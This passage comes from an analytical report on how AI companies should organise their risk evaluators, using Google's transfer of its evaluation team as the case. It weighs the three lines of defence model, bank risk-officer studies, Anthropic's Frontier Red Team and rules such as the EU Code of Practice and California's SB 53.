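In all the interview studies, researchers recruited at least some participants through personal contacts or referrals from earlier participants. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The studies may therefore miss people at the most secretive companies. It is unclear whether this makes the results too negative, because unhappy staff may be more eager to talk but also more afraid to.

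The researchers' questions also influenced the answers. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, while Wang and colleagues asked what had persuaded companies to do more. Each group heard many examples of what it asked about, so the scarcity of success stories in Ali and colleagues' study is weak evidence that successes were rare.

Most of the employers are anonymous, which protects the interviewees but prevents anyone from checking their accounts against company records. Readers also can't tell whether the success stories in two studies come from the same company. The agreement among more than 120 papers is less impressive because researchers have been recruiting from a fairly small profession, so their studies may overlap. The interview studies in Deng and colleagues' review had an average of 27 participants, and only nine of the 161 papers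 included anyone from Asia.

People also tend to think their own work deserves more attention. Ali and colleagues tried to correct for this by interviewing four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One of them, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems "rarely surface". But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his account was no more neutral than those of the ethics staff. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

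None of these interview studies followed a team before and after a transfer. The closest in Deng and colleagues' review is by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. A researcher could interview King's evaluators twice, now and in a year, about how they learned about the last model they tested. But many DeepMind contracts forbid criticism of the company, so the evaluators might not feel free to answer.

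## Who risk evaluators should answer to: theory, bank studies and law

Risk evaluators need independence from the people who want to release a product, because a tester whose manager has promised a launch date may soften a bad result. They also need access to what developers are building, since they can't test a version they don't know about. Moving evaluators away from developers tends to increase their independence but reduce their access. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, however, staff on Google's AI responsibility team feared losing both. That can happen if the new managers have their own stake in the test results.

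### The three lines of defence

Banks and airlines have a standard way of dividing this work, known as the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could adopt it. The first line is the people who run an activity and remain responsible for its risks. In an AI company, these are the researchers and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products. The second line, usually risk, legal and compliance staff, advises the developers but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks everybody else's work and reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

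Suppose a new model might help somebody make a pathogen. The developers would have to look for the danger and reduce it. Risk staff would help write the testing rules and object if a test looked too easy. Internal auditors would check whether the whole process worked, perhaps by hiring a separate group to attack the model, and would tell the directors if it didn't. The directors need the auditors' reports because they work part-time and otherwise rely on what the executives tell them.

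Most large companies use some version of the model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he describes his own case for it as theoretical. Critics of its record in banking say risk staff are too close to the staff who make the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks they mostly concern how companies apply the model.

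Google's evaluators have never fitted neatly into this framework. Inside DeepMind they did the work of risk staff, checking models that other people had built, but like developers they reported to the executive responsible for building those models. Global Affairs already contains Google's legal and compliance staff, so the transfer puts the evaluators where the framework suggests they belong. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, would no longer supervise the people who test his products. This is a real gain in independence and probably the best theoretical argument for the transfer.

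Schuett also thinks AI companies should arguably avoid giving the duties of risk staff to their safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He would rather expand the existing risk team. Yet he notes that risk teams at big technology companies seldom worry about harm to society and mostly worry about threats to the company, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Global Affairs handles those same threats.

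If the evaluators found that long conversations with Gemini worsened some users' distress, a manager in the laboratory might dispute the finding because it could delay a release. A lawyer might accept it and want the model fixed, but prefer that nobody describe it in an email that a court could later read. A lobbyist telling legislators that new rules are unnecessary would have a reason to keep it unpublished. Facebook's policy department had a similar motive regarding research on misinformation. The transfer could therefore make it easier for the evaluators to criticise a model but harder to record or publish their findings.

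In either division, the evaluators ultimately report to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They would be independent of management only if they reported to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But then they could hardly keep running the routine tests, because they would be auditing their own work. Alphabet already has an internal audit team, and Schuett suggests that large technology companies assign some of their auditors to AI. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for such auditors across the industry. Google could leave Helen King's team in either division and have these auditors check whether the team was getting the models on time.

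### Banks whose risk officers reported to the board

Banks are the best place to test these ideas because many appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees all of a bank's risks, and then went through the same financial crisis. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how American banks organised their risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

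Only 85 of the banks, mostly large ones, disclosed enough for the researchers to establish the reporting line. In seven, the risk officer reported directly to the board, and in six to the chief executive. Most of the others probably had a less senior head of risk. Before the crisis, people in that role usually answered to the finance director.

The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value in those 18 months. Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither arrangement. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, they found that share returns were about 24 percentage points higher when the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive.

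These differences are very large, but they come from 13 banks. The study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points for the advantage of reporting to the board, and of almost zero to about 55 points for the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive.

The result for chief executives is also a little strange, because if a senior boss gives a risk officer influence, these six banks should have done better than banks where a junior head of risk answered to the finance director. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive intent on growth may neglect the risk officer's concerns. But banks with unusually risky businesses may also have been the most likely to have their risk officer report to the chief executive. The researchers had no statistical method that could rule out such hidden differences.

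Having the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no significant difference to its returns. Banks with a risk committee of directors had lower returns unless the committee met often. By the study's estimates, this disadvantage disappeared at between six and seven meetings a year, but the average committee met about four times.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power risk managers had at 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. A bank scored higher on their index if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if their pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors' risk committee included an independent member with financial experience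 and met more often than average. The index did not include the reporting line.

The researchers focused mainly on *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7% a day. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks), its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For the average bank, that would be a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. An index one standard deviation higher before the crisis was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

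The effect is modest but more believable than the one Aebi and colleagues found, because it comes from 16 years of data. The largest estimate compares each bank with itself at other times, which rules out lasting differences in culture as an explanation. A bank that has become more cautious might still strengthen its risk team and cut its risks at the same time, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli think this does happen, but their further tests suggest it isn't the whole explanation.

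They also found that banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. So a crisis may not be enough to make a company give its risk staff more power.

### Banks that appointed risk officers and took more risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer later made more use of new, complex derivatives, the kind of financial contract that helped spread losses in the 2008 financial crisis.

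Their first explanation is that risk officers came in aiming to earn the most profit for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed a good way to do it. Pernell said that the officers "rebranded themselves", according to the American Sociological Association. The second is *moral licensing*, in which doing something responsible makes people feel freer to take risks afterwards. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell suggests that hiring a risk officer led other managers to think somebody else was dealing with the danger, so they had less reason to police themselves.

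The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power risk managers had, while Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed a risk officer. An officer can have the title but little power. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold many derivatives without having the worst days on the stock market. Banks with larger derivatives businesses scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, so some may have appointed a risk officer because they expected to trade more.

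A change in the law allowed a cleaner test. American rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required a board risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had them. If these functions reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add them.

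Risk fell in both groups, but no faster at the 14 banks that had to form a committee than at the 38 that already had one. At banks that had to appoint a risk officer, share-price volatility was higher than the comparison would predict, by about 23% of the typical level. But there were only four such banks, and the effect disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The safest reading is that compulsory appointments made little difference in either direction. Yet the average bank's filings mentioned "risk" 322 times in 2015, up from 170 in 2005, which is a reason not to treat a long safety report as proof of strong controls.

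### What carries over to AI

None of these studies compares risk officers who report to the head of trading with those who report to the head of lobbying, the closest equivalent to Google's choice. Aebi and colleagues' result favours reporting to the board, which Google hasn't chosen, and gives no reason to prefer Global Affairs to DeepMind or the reverse.

Even reporting to the board might help less at an AI company than at a bank. The bank studies mostly measured losses to shareholders, whom directors are supposed to protect. If a model helps somebody carry out a chemical attack, most of the harm falls on strangers. Directors would care about that too, but their ordinary financial duties give them less reason to pay for preventing it. Lawsuits and regulation turn some harm to strangers into a cost for the company, and Global Affairs notices such costs first. That is an argument for the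 transfer, but it applies only to harm that a court or regulator could trace back to Google.

Ellul and Yerramilli's findings are easier to apply because they suggest looking at the evaluators' standing. By that measure, whether King keeps her place on DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council may matter more than her team's budget.

Moral licensing is a danger at Google too. Gemini's developers could come to see finding dangerous abilities as Global Affairs' job, particularly once the evaluators no longer work in the same laboratory. The evaluators might also adopt their new division's aims, as the banks' risk officers did, and start to see a good result as one that keeps Google out of trouble. Nobody has shown that either is happening. Google could check for moral licensing by counting the serious problems that developers report before the evaluators find them.

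### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

An AI company can put its testers on the policy side and still publish uncomfortable results. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's Claude models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Fortune reported in September 2025 that the team, then about 15 people, was part of the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark rather than the technical side.

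In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the Anthropic Institute, a new research body that also studies the effects of AI on society and the economy. Clark leads the institute, and another executive runs public policy. The testers still work under Clark but no longer share a department with the lobbyists, so they are a weaker precedent for Google's 2026 arrangement than they were in 2025.

The team publishes technical reports under its own name. In April 2026 it described how Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, while Anthropic was limiting that model to selected partners. A product manager would have had little reason to spend staff time on such a report, but it is a large part of the work for an executive who tells governments what AI can do. The best argument for placing the team in a policy department is that managers there have an audience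 for the findings and know how to reach it.

But Anthropic campaigns for stricter rules on powerful AI, so alarming results support its case in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it. Whether or not he is right, the team's findings usually support the company's lobbying. At a company that wants lighter rules, such findings would often undermine its lobbying, and the same reporting line could discourage publication. A harder test for Anthropic would be publishing a result that hurt its own case, such as a finding that a danger it had warned legislators about was much smaller than it had thought.

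### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, deals most directly with who should answer to whom. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, including help with weapons.

Signatories must define who oversees these risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. This structure is close to the three lines of defence with a board above them. One way to comply is to put support and monitoring under a senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. The head of Global Affairs could meet that condition, unlike the head of a laboratory. Google may have had this in mind, although the published accounts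 of the transfer don't mention the Code.

The Code also requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power, as well as the access to information that the evaluators were afraid of losing. If King's team stopped hearing about new versions of Gemini, Google could be breaking its commitment even if the team reported to the right people.

A signatory's safety framework describes how the company has allocated responsibility, and the company gives the framework and any updates to the EU's AI Office. The office should therefore notice a change of reporting line if the old version named the executive in charge. The public might not notice, because companies can publish a summary that leaves out sensitive details.

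California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less likely to reveal the change. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their internal governance, and must explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. Google's published rules name no team or division, so the transfer may not have required an explanation.

SB 53 is more useful to the evaluators. It protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An evaluator who thought the transfer had left a dangerous ability untested could therefore reach the board without going through Global Affairs. The law defines catastrophic risk by very large numbers of casualties or very costly damage, so the channel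 would seldom help an evaluator with worrying results about chatbots and mental health.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A change in reporting lines isn't an incident, so the transfer alone would probably go unnoticed in New York too. The state has assigned oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services, whose staff have long experience of asking banks who supervises their risk managers.

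Illinois may come closer. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could find out whether evaluators had received models late by interviewing them and reading their correspondence, but not by only comparing Google's published framework with its published reports. The audits begin in 2028, when the team will have spent more than a year in Global Affairs, so there will be no audit from before the move for comparison.

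### The case for outside evaluators

On a stricter view, the choice between DeepMind and Global Affairs hardly matters, because only people outside Google can be independent of it. In either division, Google sets the evaluators' pay and can dismiss them. It has also bound many DeepMind staff to contracts that forbid criticism. A government institute or a non-profit research group has no stake in a Gemini release and can publish a result that Google dislikes.

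The strongest reply is that outsiders have less access in exchange for their independence. Schuett points out that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and that an audit typically covers a single point in time. Google's developers change Gemini continually. An outside group that gets one version for two weeks can't know which earlier version behaved differently or which tests are worth running unless someone inside Google tells them.

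OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can depend on such a person. OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company. Whatever the reason, an independent evaluator had been getting information through an employee the company could remove.

A legal right of access would weaken this reply. Bank examiners can demand documents, so they don't have to rely on a helpful contact. The EU's Code already asks signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their most capable models, but it allows exceptions, such as when a company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. But even examiners with full powers visit a bank whose own staff have been recording its risks every day. Outside evaluators can make it harder for Google to hide a bad result, but they can't replace the 90 people who are supposed to find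 it first. The most useful record an auditor could request from those people would show when they received each version of Gemini and when users did.
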